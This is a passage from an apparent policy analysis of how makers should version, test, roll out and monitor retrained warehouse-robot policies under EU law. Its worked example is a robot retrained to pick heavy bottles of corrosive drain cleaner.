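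An independent check may solve this problem. A barcode reader could compare the packet with the prescription and keep the gripper closed if they differ. Such checks work when an error has a simple, measurable sign. It is much harder to write a rule that stops a household robot from putting bleach in a drinks bottle or leaving a pan too close to a curtain. For these tasks, the maker has to test each release of the policy for serious mistakes.

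### A warehouse robot learns to pick bottles

Suppose a warehouse robot handles parcels of up to 2 kg. A customer starts selling drain cleaner in bottles that weigh 6 kg, and the maker retrains the policy to pick them. The arm can lift the bottles, but the original risk assessment did not cover them. The table shows how far current EU law and technology support each step of the update:

| Step | Legal counterpart | Technical counterpart |
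|---|---|---|
| Give the release a version number and hash | Partial, for software needed for safety | Yes |
| List the robots due to receive it | **None** | Yes, if they are connected |
| Read the version on any maker's robot | Partial, with no common format | **None** |
| Assess the impact | Partial, through risk assessment | Partial |
| Test for regressions on existing goods | **None specific** | Yes, but no shared scenarios |
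| Tell the warehouse what will change | **None for ordinary updates** | Yes |
| Release in stages and keep the old version | **None** | Yes |
| Report drops and near misses | **None** | No common definitions |

The maker identifies the new weights by their hash and records which robots will receive them. It also checks that the safety layer's hash has not changed.

The maker starts the impact assessment with the goods. The bottles are heavier, so the arm takes longer to stop. With the braking time from the earlier example, slowing the arm to 1.1 m/s when it carries a bottle would restore the original safety margin. The contents are also corrosive, and a dropped bottle could splash someone standing well outside the 1.2-metre zone. The maker can identify both hazards before it trains anything, but it has to test the retrained robot to find out whether retraining has made it worse at handling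 soft bags.

The choice of safeguard affects the legal result. If the maker did not plan for such goods and has to add a splash screen with an interlock connected to the safety controls, the change is probably a substantial modification. The maker must then repeat the conformity assessment, although it can usually do so itself. If it decides that slower movement and a padded tray are enough, the same new hazard may not lead to a new assessment. Either way, the maker does not have to ask an authority first, or keep the kind of record Regulation 156 requires to explain why it thought no approval was necessary.

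The maker then runs the old and new releases on the same bins of existing goods and examines every pick that only the new one fails. For the bottles, it fills samples with water. To show with 95% confidence that the robot drops fewer than one in 1,000, it needs 3,000 picks without a drop. At 600 picks an hour, this takes five hours, much less time than a carmaker would need for similar evidence. The maker also measures how far the arm travels after a stop command with a full bottle, which checks the assumption behind the safety layer.

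The first release goes to one picking station, away from the main walkways. Under EU workplace safety law, the warehouse must itself assess risks to its staff, so it needs to know that the robot will start handling corrosive liquids. The maker keeps the old weights on the robot in case it has to restore them. The robot cannot pick the bottles with those weights, so the warehouse must have people ready to take over that work.

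After release, the maker counts drops, safety stops and human interventions separately for each version. A rise in safety stops is a useful warning even if nobody is hurt, because it may mean the new policy makes the robot reach towards people more often and the fixed layer keeps correcting it. The maker does not have to report such a rise routinely, but it must take corrective action if it has reason to believe that the robot no longer meets the safety requirements, and it must inform the authorities if the robot presents a risk.

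If a bottle then breaks and injures a worker, an inspector can ask for the five-year log of safety-software versions. But the picking policy that dropped the bottle may not count as safety software. If it doesn't, the log might show only that the safety layer had not changed, and the inspector would have to rely on the maker's own records to find out which release the robot was using.
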